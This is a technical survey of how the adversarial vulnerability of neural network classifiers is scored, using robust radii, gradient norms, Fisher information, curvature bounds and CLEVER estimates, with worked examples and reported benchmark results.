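# Scoring the vulnerability of neural networks with gradient norms, sensitivity estimates and certified robustness bounds

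## What a vulnerability score tries to measure

A vulnerability score is a number meant to predict how small a deliberate change to an input can be and still change a neural network's answer. Researchers compute such scores mostly for classifiers, networks that sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph. Attacking a classifier directly tests how fragile it is, but strong attacks are slow, and a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. Researchers are therefore interested in quantities that come from the network itself: the length of its gradient, an estimate of how steeply its output varies near the input, or a proved distance from the input within which its answer cannot change.

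In 2013, Biggio and colleagues described the underlying weakness in support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues independently described it in deep image classifiers. The weakness persists, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists cases in which altered images made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

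### Class scores and sizes of change

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most networks then apply softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give positive values that add up to 1, like probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so it never changes the prediction. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. With logits of 7, 2 and 1, the margin is 5, and softmax gives the top class e⁵ ≈ 148 times the probability of the runner-up.

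A large margin does not by itself show that a network is robust, because the margin is measured in units of score, while the size of an attack is measured in units of input. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger but changes none of the network's predictions, so the same attacks still succeed.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model's answer changes. Researchers usually measure the size of the change, δ, with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input's components, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any component. These norms can give very different values for the same change, so a robustness figure is meaningful only if its norm is stated. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures,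 consists of 3,072 numbers, which most researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.7 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1.

The quantity that all the scores are after is the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which answer(x + δ) ≠ answer(x)

The radius is the distance from an input x to the nearest input where the model's answer switches. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls it the input margin, and other writers call it the "minimum distortion" or "distance to the decision boundary". The radius measures how stable the answer is, not whether it is right. If a model is confidently wrong at x, a large radius guarantees only that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

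### The linear case, where the score is exact

For a linear classifier, the radius has a closed formula. With two classes, the gap between their scores is w·x + b, where w holds the weights. Suppose w = (3, 4) and the gap at the current input is 5. A change (δ₁, δ₂) to the input reaches the boundary when 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −5, and the radius is the size of the smallest such change.

| Norm of the change | Cheapest change | Norm of the weights | Robust radius |
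|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | ℓ2: 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.71, −0.71) | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1.25) | ℓ∞: 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

In ℓ2, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary points directly opposite the weight vector. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest component, so moving the second coordinate as far as the first doesn't increase the norm, and both weights contribute in full. In ℓ1, a unit of movement adds the same amount to the norm in any coordinate, so the smallest perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight.

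The norm in the third column is the dual of the norm in the first. For changes measured in ℓp, the dual norm is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size ‖δ‖p can move a linear score by at most ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, and some change of that size achieves this maximum. Dividing the gap by the dual norm of the weights therefore gives the exact radius.

Using the wrong norm can distort a vulnerability ranking. For example, two linear functions with weights w = (3, 4) and w = (5, 0), each with a gap of 5, both have a radius of 1 in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the radius is 0.71 for (3, 4) and 1 for (5, 0). The choice of norm also matters for gradients, because the gradient of a curved function plays the same role locally as w does here.

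With more than two classes, the robust radius of a linear model is the smallest of its distances to the rival classes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates each distance by dividing the score gap by the dual norm of the difference in weights. The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest rival. A class that trails by 5 with a weight difference of length 5 is at distance 1, while a class that trails by 6 with a weight difference of length 10 is at distance 0.6. So even for a linear model, the logit margin can rank inputs differently from the robust radius. The margin is a reliable substitute only when all the weight differences have equal length.

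### A running example with two bends

Modern networks bend. The commonest source of bends is the ReLU, the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The later sections compute their scores on one tiny network built from two of them:

g(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

The network assigns x to the positive class when g(x) is above 0 and to the negative class otherwise. For x below −1, both ReLUs output zero and g(x) is 0. Between −1 and 0, only the first ReLU is active and g(x) equals x + 1. Above 0, both are active, their slopes cancel, and g(x) stays at 1.

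At the input x = 0.2, g = 1, so the answer is positive. Increasing x never changes the answer. If x decreases, the answer stays positive along the flat stretch down to 0 and then along the slope, until it changes at x = −1. The robust radius is therefore 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and it is the same in all three norms because the input is a single number. The flat piece containing 0.2 gives no information about where the boundary lies, so finding the radius requires looking at the sloped piece next to it.

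### Why exact radii are out of reach for large networks

Checking the next linear piece is easy in a network with one input and two ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear within any fixed on/off pattern, so a solver can handle each pattern with linear methods. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The solver has to branch on every neuron except those that provably stay on, or stay off, throughout the region of interest.

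In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended earlier work by Katz and colleagues and proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that works for every such network. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, which means a general method for finding adversarial examples would also solve 3SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a formula.

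Approximating the radius is also hard, at least in ℓ1. Weng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons).

These are worst-case results about specially built networks, and trained networks are somewhat easier to check. Solvers have also improved a lot since 2018, when a single check on a network with 300 hidden neurons could take hours. Still, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for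 each check. On one of the classifiers, 14% of the checks timed out.

Those networks were trained with a method designed to make robustness provable, so they are easier to verify than most. Each check also answered only a yes-or-no question at one fixed perturbation size. Finding a radius takes a series of such checks, each halving the interval that contains it. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. For a large network in ordinary use, the exact radius is not available.

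### Bounds above and below

What people can compute instead falls on either side of it:

certified radius ≤ robust radius ≤ attack distance

The attack distance is the size of the smallest successful change a particular attack found. It cannot be below the robust radius, which is the size of the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. The certified radius is a proved lower bound on the robust radius, so no change smaller than it alters the answer. In the running example, the robust radius is 1.2. An attack that moves from 0.2 to −1.5 succeeds at distance 1.7, and a proof that covers changes up to 0.5 is valid but loose.

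Suppose a user cares about changes up to size ε. The answer is safe if the certified radius exceeds ε, and vulnerable if the attack distance is ε or less. If neither holds, the answer could be safe or vulnerable, and a failed attack doesn't settle which.

Some attacks give a looser upper bound than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two attacks on the same small digit classifier and measured the average change to an image as a fraction of the image's length. The average was 0.2 for their iterative method and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of preset size. The network therefore looked five times as robust under the cruder attack.

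Strong attacks can come very close to the exact radius. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, one of them plain random noise, on networks small enough for an exact solver (about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters). The smallest distance that any attack found for each image averaged 4.1% above the exact radius on handwritten digits and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. This result is encouraging for the use of attack distances as a reference, but it covers only small networks and images for which the solver proved an optimum. On average, the solver failed to do so for 12% of the digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

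Gradient scores and CLEVER, which divides the class-score gap by a steepness estimated from sampled gradients, have no fixed place in this ordering because they are estimates and can fall above or below the radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound and compared it with the ℓ2 distances of successful attacks on the image classifier Inception-v3. When the attack aimed for the least likely class, CLEVER exceeded the attack distance on 25% of the images, so it cannot have been a lower bound for those images. Such a score may still rank inputs well, but it cannot serve as a guarantee.

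### Ranking inputs and ranking models

A vulnerability score can show which of a single model's answers are fragile, so that a system might send those cases to a person. It can also show which of several models is harder to attack. Comparing models requires summarising the radii of many inputs in one number, and the choice of summary affects the comparison.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the size of the perturbation their attack needs to change a model's prediction, divide it by the length of the input, and average the result over a test set. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, fixes a perturbation size and reports the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. These two methods can rank models differently. Suppose the smallest perturbations that change model A's predictions on three inputs have sizes 0.02,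 0.02 and 0.50, while for model B the size is 0.04 on all three. A has the higher average, 0.18 compared with 0.04, but at a fixed size of 0.03, B withstands attack on all three inputs and A on only one.

A model's place on the leaderboard also doesn't show which inputs are vulnerable. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. An attacker can therefore flip the model's correct answer on about 18 of every 100 images, but neither percentage identifies which ones. Ranking inputs is worthwhile for a model like this, whereas an undefended model that gets every input wrong under attack at the chosen size has no robust inputs to separate from the rest.

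A score used to compare models must also account for differences in logit scale. Multiplying all of one model's logits by a positive constant doesn't change how its inputs rank by logit margin. But the scale can differ between models, so their raw margins or raw gradient norms may not be comparable. Dividing the margin by its gradient norm cancels the scale factor.

### Checking a ranking against attacks

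Three measures of agreement recur in the literature, and four made-up inputs are enough to illustrate them. A higher score is supposed to indicate a more robust input.

| Input | Robust radius | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 |
| D | 0.09 | 7 |

Kendall's τ is the number of input pairs that the score ranks in the right order, minus the number it ranks in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs are right and one (B and C) is wrong, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

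The other two measures need a cut-off. With a cut-off of ε = 0.03, A and B are vulnerable and C and D are robust. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random vulnerable input as more vulnerable than a random robust one, and guessing gives 0.5. The score ranks three of the four vulnerable–robust pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The false-alarm rate at 95% caught, a harsher measure, is the share of robust inputs that trigger the alarm when the threshold is set so that 95% of the vulnerable inputs trigger it. Catching both A and B requires flagging every score up to 4. That also flags C, one of the two robust inputs, so the false-alarm rate is 50%. A security team might care most about this last figure because it measures how often robust inputs are flagged when almost no vulnerable ones are missed.

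The choice of ε can make a score look better than it is. When ε is lowered to 0.015, only A is vulnerable, so the AUROC rises to 1 and the false alarms disappear, even though τ is unchanged and the score still ranks B and C in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues proved in general that the logit margin separates vulnerable from robust inputs perfectly at every ε if and only if it ranks all inputs in the same order as the robust radius.

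Nobody knows the true radii of a large network, so real studies use attack distances as the reference. Ngnawé and colleagues measured theirs on 10,000 test images per model, using an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point with no limit on perturbation size. They checked these distances by comparing the share of images that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255 with each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, which is close, but this checks the distances at only one size. Where the attack overestimates the distance, a score that correctly marked the input as fragile looks less accurate than it is.

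## Gradient norms at a single input

For a linear classifier, dividing the score gap by the dual norm of the weights gives the exact robust radius. A deep network has no single weight vector linking its input to its output, but near a given input the gradient can stand in for one, because it lists how fast the output changes with each component of the input. Computing the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass, about as much work as one step of an attack. Researchers still use gradient norms as scores. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) includes the average gradient norm among its indicators of sensitivity, along with measures of how much the gradient's size and direction vary around the input.

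### The largest first-order increase in loss

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The loss is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero, so an attacker tries to raise it. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the input x. For a small change δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

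L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Only the last term depends on δ, and it is linear, with g in place of the weights. So for changes of size at most ε in ℓp, whose dual norm is ℓq,

largest increase in loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖q

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this result as a lemma, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, still uses it to explain why adversarial examples exist. In ℓ∞, the most harmful change moves every component by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there, as the fast gradient sign method does.

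Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a loss gradient of +0.01 or −0.01. Moving every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction raises the loss by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.006. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

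### A rate and a distance

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, proposed comparing the vulnerability of images by the size of the loss gradient at each one. A Lipschitz constant is a single number for the whole model, so it can't distinguish one image from another. They justified using the gradient with a one-step attack. If the gradient is zero, the attack doesn't move the image, and if the gradient is very large, a small step changes the loss a lot.

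The norm of the loss gradient is a rate, in units of loss per unit of input. To turn it into a distance, Finlay and colleagues divide the loss that the attacker still has to add by the gradient norm:

distance ≈ (ℓ₀ − L(x)) / ‖g‖q

Here ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which the network misclassifies the image. Its value depends on how the probability is spread over the other classes. With ten classes, the predicted class can change at any loss between log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 10 ≈ 2.30, so for an image with a loss near zero the estimate is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

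Working with the class scores avoids this problem, because the answer always switches where the gap between two scores reaches zero. Let m be the gap between the predicted class and a rival. The ratio score is

distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖q

taken over all rivals, with the smallest value kept. In the running example at x = −0.5, the gap is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so the ratio is 0.5, which is exact because the boundary at −1 lies on the same linear piece.

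The DeepFool attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applies this formula repeatedly. At each step, it replaces each gap with its linear approximation at the current point, picks the rival with the smallest ratio and moves to where that approximation reaches zero. It then recomputes the gradients, and it stops when the answer changes. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total change to the input by 2%. With two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding a root.

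The ratio score is the length of DeepFool's first step. Even the full attack may miss the smallest change, because its search is greedy.

### How confidence distorts the loss gradient

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the norm of its gradient is

‖g‖ = (1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

The first factor is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class, so a confident network has a small loss gradient even if its scores change sharply with the input. Suppose the gap at some input is 1 and its gradient has norm 1. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every decision and robust radius unchanged.

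| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | Norm of the loss gradient | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 1 |

Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the loss gradient about 600 times smaller, so the network looks less sensitive. Shrinking the logits also lowers the loss gradient, because the logits' own gradients shrink faster than the prediction's uncertainty grows. The ratio score stays at 1 in both cases.

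The same distortion can reverse the ranking of two images within one model. Suppose the gap is 10 at image A and its gradient norm is 20, while at image B both are 1. To first order, A is at distance 0.5 from the boundary and B is at distance 1, so A is more fragile. But the loss gradient norm is about 0.0009 at A and 0.27 at B, so ranking by loss gradient would make B appear more fragile.

The scale of a network's logits also affects attacks that follow the loss gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed perturbation size. The attack achieved little because the network was so confident that almost every component of its loss gradient was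 zero in finite-precision arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. The paper therefore proposed a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's logit and its highest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that the scale cancels.

This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients are tiny or misleading although the model's answers remain easy to change. It occurs in more than one defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used an attack that rescales the logits to expose a subtler case, and Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same effect in language classifiers with badly miscalibrated confidence. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example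 Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, asked researchers to publish gradient norms alongside attack results, because a failed attack on a model with tiny gradients is weak evidence of robustness.

Finlay and colleagues concluded that a network's median attack distance is inversely proportional to its average loss-gradient norm, but their CIFAR-10 results only partly fit this rule. Their undefended network had a mean gradient norm of 1.90 and a median ℓ2 attack distance of 0.09. Training with a light gradient penalty cut the norm to 0.55 and raised the distance to 0.31. Both changed by a factor of about 3.4, consistent with inverse proportionality. A heavier penalty raised the distance to 0.52, but the norm was 1.02, almost double that of the lightly penalised network. Across all six CIFAR-10 networks, the vulnerability rankings given by gradient norm and attack distance have a Kendall's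 τ of only 0.33. The four CIFAR-100 networks follow the rule more closely.

Lower confidence in the heavily penalised networks would produce this pattern, and training on adversarial examples (adversarial training) can have a similar effect. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) ranks training images by difficulty using the average input-gradient norm, and found that adversarial training shifted the norms upwards, leaving fewer images with small ones. Judged by the loss gradient alone, the adversarially trained model would look more fragile than one trained without adversarial examples.

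### The Fisher information score

A loss gradient also requires the correct label, which nobody has for a new input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a score that needs no label because it measures how far a small change can shift the network's whole list of class probabilities. For each class k with probability pₖ, let qₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input. The Fisher information matrix is the probability-weighted sum

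F = Σ pₖ qₖqₖᵀ

A small input change δ shifts the output probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a given ℓ2 length, the change along F's leading eigenvector shifts the probabilities most, and the largest eigenvalue, λ, measures the size of that shift. Zhang and colleagues average λ over a set of images, and a higher average means a more sensitive model. They also report the average of 1/λ, where a higher value means a less sensitive model.

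The score has a simple relation to the Jacobian, the matrix J whose rows are the input gradients of the logits. For a softmax classifier,

F = JᵀBJ, where B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is therefore the covariance of a row of J picked at random, with probability pₖ for row k. If one class has nearly all the probability, almost every pick gives the same row, so the covariance is close to zero unless the rows have extremely large norms.

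For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, F has about 23 billion entries, but power iteration can find λ without storing them. It starts with a vector b, multiplies it by F, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of b along the leading eigenvector more than the rest, so b gradually turns towards that eigenvector and the factor by which F scales b approaches λ. Zhang and colleagues start with the gradient of the most likely class. To multiply b by F, they take its dot product with the gradient qₖ of each class k, multiply the result by the class's probability, and add up the qₖ with these weights. With ten classes, this requires only ten gradients.

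Rescaling the logits can make a model more confident and lower λ without changing any robust radius. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that the small covariance of a highly confident model indicates "a stable and robust region". With two classes, λ = p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖², which is 0.197 when the gap m and its gradient norm are both 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 increases the squared gradient norm 100-fold but reduces p(1 − p) to about 0.000045, so λ falls to 0.0045 and the model looks 43 times less sensitive. Multiplying them by 2 instead raises λ to 0.42, so the model looks about twice as sensitive. Within one model, inputs classified with high confidence may still tend to lie farther from the decision boundary, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

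The paper reports a strong correlation between the score and adversarial vulnerability. The evidence comes from 500-image samples and two 20-step attacks: PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change that causes a misclassification. These are the results for four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Mean λ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
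| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The score agrees with CW on the order of five of the six pairs of networks (τ = 0.67) and with PGD on four of the six (τ = 0.33). A random ordering of four networks would agree with CW on at least five pairs one time in six, so this is weak evidence for the score. The agreement with CW does not hold across datasets. For ResNet18, the mean λ is 5.95 on medical images, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, but CW succeeds on 37%, 95% and 62% of images respectively, so it succeeds least often on the dataset with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across datasets reflect the data as well as the model.

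Their much stronger correlation coefficients, 0.80 to 0.90, are weak evidence about attacks because they compare the score with a Lipschitz constant approximated by the gradient at the same input, so both quantities are functions of the same gradient. A comparison before and after adversarial training is better evidence. Training a ResNet18 against CW reduced λ by 66% and CW's success rate by 68%, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of images, a drop of only 13%.

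The score also took about three times as long to compute on ResNet18 as the PGD attack, which removes much of the reason for using a score instead of the attack.

### Input dimension

Larger images give an attacker more components to change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from a linear model that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of input components, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights.

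Standard initialisation gives the weights of a neuron with d inputs a variance of about 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. If an ℓ∞ attack moves each input by ε in the harmful direction, the neuron's output changes by about d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d. That is roughly 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image and 388ε for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for deep ReLU networks under five assumptions:

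- Each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- No path through the network crosses the same layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Under these assumptions, the ℓ2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on d. The ℓ1 norm, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, grows as √d if every pixel also has the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks satisfy this condition exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do. The number and arrangement of layers don't affect how either norm scales with d.

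The theorem assumes an untrained network and doesn't cover residual connections, which most modern image networks have. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also studies networks with random weights, and uses a lower bound on the gradient norm to prove that small adversarial changes exist.

To test whether the scaling survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The copies add no information, so a classifier that first averaged each block of copies would be exactly as robust to ℓ∞ changes at 256 pixels as at 32. But the trained networks' average ℓ1 gradient norms still grew in proportion to √d, and their vulnerability grew too, while their accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Stronger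 adversarial training flattened the trend and eventually removed it, but reduced accuracy somewhat. The dependence on image size therefore comes from ordinary training, and developers can counteract it.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found that adversarial examples become consistently easier to make as resolution rises. On its VegSeed images, the mean squared change needed for an attack fell from 0.00067 at 64 pixels to 0.00004 at 400. The typical change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of about 4, less than the factor of 6.25 expected from √d scaling.

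Anyone comparing models should therefore check that they take inputs of the same size. At a single input size, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient norms were almost perfectly proportional across training methods, so either would rank the networks in nearly the same order. The ratio between the norms changes with input size, so they are not interchangeable across resolutions. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, so an average over training images can make a network look more robust than it is on new ones.

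### Curvature

All of these scores use slopes at x, but slopes change on the way to the boundary. The ratio score overestimates the distance to the boundary where the slope steepens along the way and underestimates it where the slope flattens. For example, if the gap is 4 − x², then at x = 1 the gap is 3 and its slope has size 2, so the ratio score is 1.5, but the gap reaches zero at x = 2, a distance of 1. If the gap is x² − 1, then at x = 3 the ratio score is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, but the true distance is 2.

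The second-order expansion adds the missing term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue ν is the strongest upward curvature of the loss in any direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to bound the smallest ℓ2 change that fools a two-class model. If c is the increase in loss needed to change the answer, then

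smallest change ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the first-order estimate is 1 for any curvature ν. The bound falls from 0.73 at ν = 1 to 0.36 at ν = 10 and 0.13 at ν = 100.

The corresponding upper bound depends on how well the gradient lines up with the direction of strongest curvature. If the two directions coincide, the bounds are equal. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 for an ordinary network, where 1 is perfect and two random directions would give about 0.02. At that alignment, the bounds for ν = 10 are 0.36 and 0.41, so the first-order estimate is about two and a half times too large. These bounds assume that the quadratic approximation holds all the way to the boundary, so they are not certified radii.

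The damage shows up in attacks. The same researchers attacked a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples, allowing changes of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm.

| Attack | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (1 step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

One full step along the initial gradient left 38% of the ordinary network's answers correct, while an attack that recomputed the gradient left almost none correct. After fine-tuning, the curvature was much lower and one step was nearly as effective as twenty. The gradient at the original input therefore predicts how the network behaves near that input much better for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one.

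To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0% after normal training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Curvature therefore accounts for a good part of the difference. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a related result about the gap between class scores. Individual scores may curve sharply as long as they curve together, because only the curvature of the gap matters. The activation function also affects curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that part of the Hessian comes from the activation's second derivative, and finds that networks with more sharply curved activations have larger top Hessian eigenvalues.

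Simon-Gabriel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with one architecture and several kinds of regularisation, and the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, which they took as evidence that first-order effects dominate. The difference in perturbation size explains at least some of the disagreement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a third of 4/255. The first-order term grows with ε and the second-order term with ε², so curvature matters about three times as much, relative to the slope, at the larger size. Many of their networks were also trained with gradient penalties or adversarial examples, and at least adversarial training is known to reduce curvature. Gradient norms are most reliable for small perturbations and smooth networks.

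Second-order terms don't help with ReLU networks, because the logits are linear on each piece and their second derivatives are zero except at the bends, where they don't exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which picks up the bends in between. In the running example at x = 0.2, the gap is 1 and its gradient is 0. The ratio score is therefore infinite, the loss gradient and the Fisher score are both 0, and DeepFool cannot take its first step, although the robust radius is 1.2. At x = −0.1, which is 0.3 away, the slope is 1 and the ratio score is 0.9, exactly the distance to the boundary.

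## Estimating sensitivity by sampling gradients around the input

A score that samples gradients around the input can detect slopes that the gradient at the input misses. The best-known such score is Weng and colleagues' CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It still has its own section in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review of ways to measure and limit a network's steepness.

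### From steepness to distance

Let m(x) be the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class at the input x. Suppose that within a distance R of x, the gap never changes by more than L per unit of distance. This L is the gap's local Lipschitz constant. For any change δ no larger than R,

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The rival can't overtake the predicted class while the right-hand side is positive. So if L is correct, the smaller of m(x)/L and R is a certified radius against that rival.

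L equals the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient in the ball of radius R around x. Weng and colleagues proved that this also holds for ReLU networks if one-sided slopes replace gradients at the bends. The ratio score from the previous section divides the same gap by the gradient norm at x alone, while CLEVER divides it by an estimate of the largest norm in the ball. This maximum is hard to find because the ball has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image of the usual size.

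### The calculation

For one input and one rival class, CLEVER takes six steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap at each point and take its dual norm.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
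6. Divide the gap at the input by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

To cover attacks that aim for any wrong class, the user repeats this procedure for every wrong class and keeps the smallest result. Weng and colleagues used R = 5 throughout. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library that includes CLEVER, explains that the score is capped because slopes may be steeper outside the ball.

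In the running example, a ball of radius 5 around 0.2 runs from −4.8 to 5.2. The slope is 1 between −1 and 0, a tenth of the ball, and 0 elsewhere. A batch of 1,024 points is practically certain to include some from the sloped stretch, so the largest slope in every batch is 1. The gap at 0.2 is also 1, so the CLEVER score is 1/1 = 1, below the robust radius of 1.2. The score is 0.2 too low because the bound applies the largest slope to the whole path, including the flat stretch between 0.2 and 0. With R = 0.5, the cap would reduce the score to 0.5.

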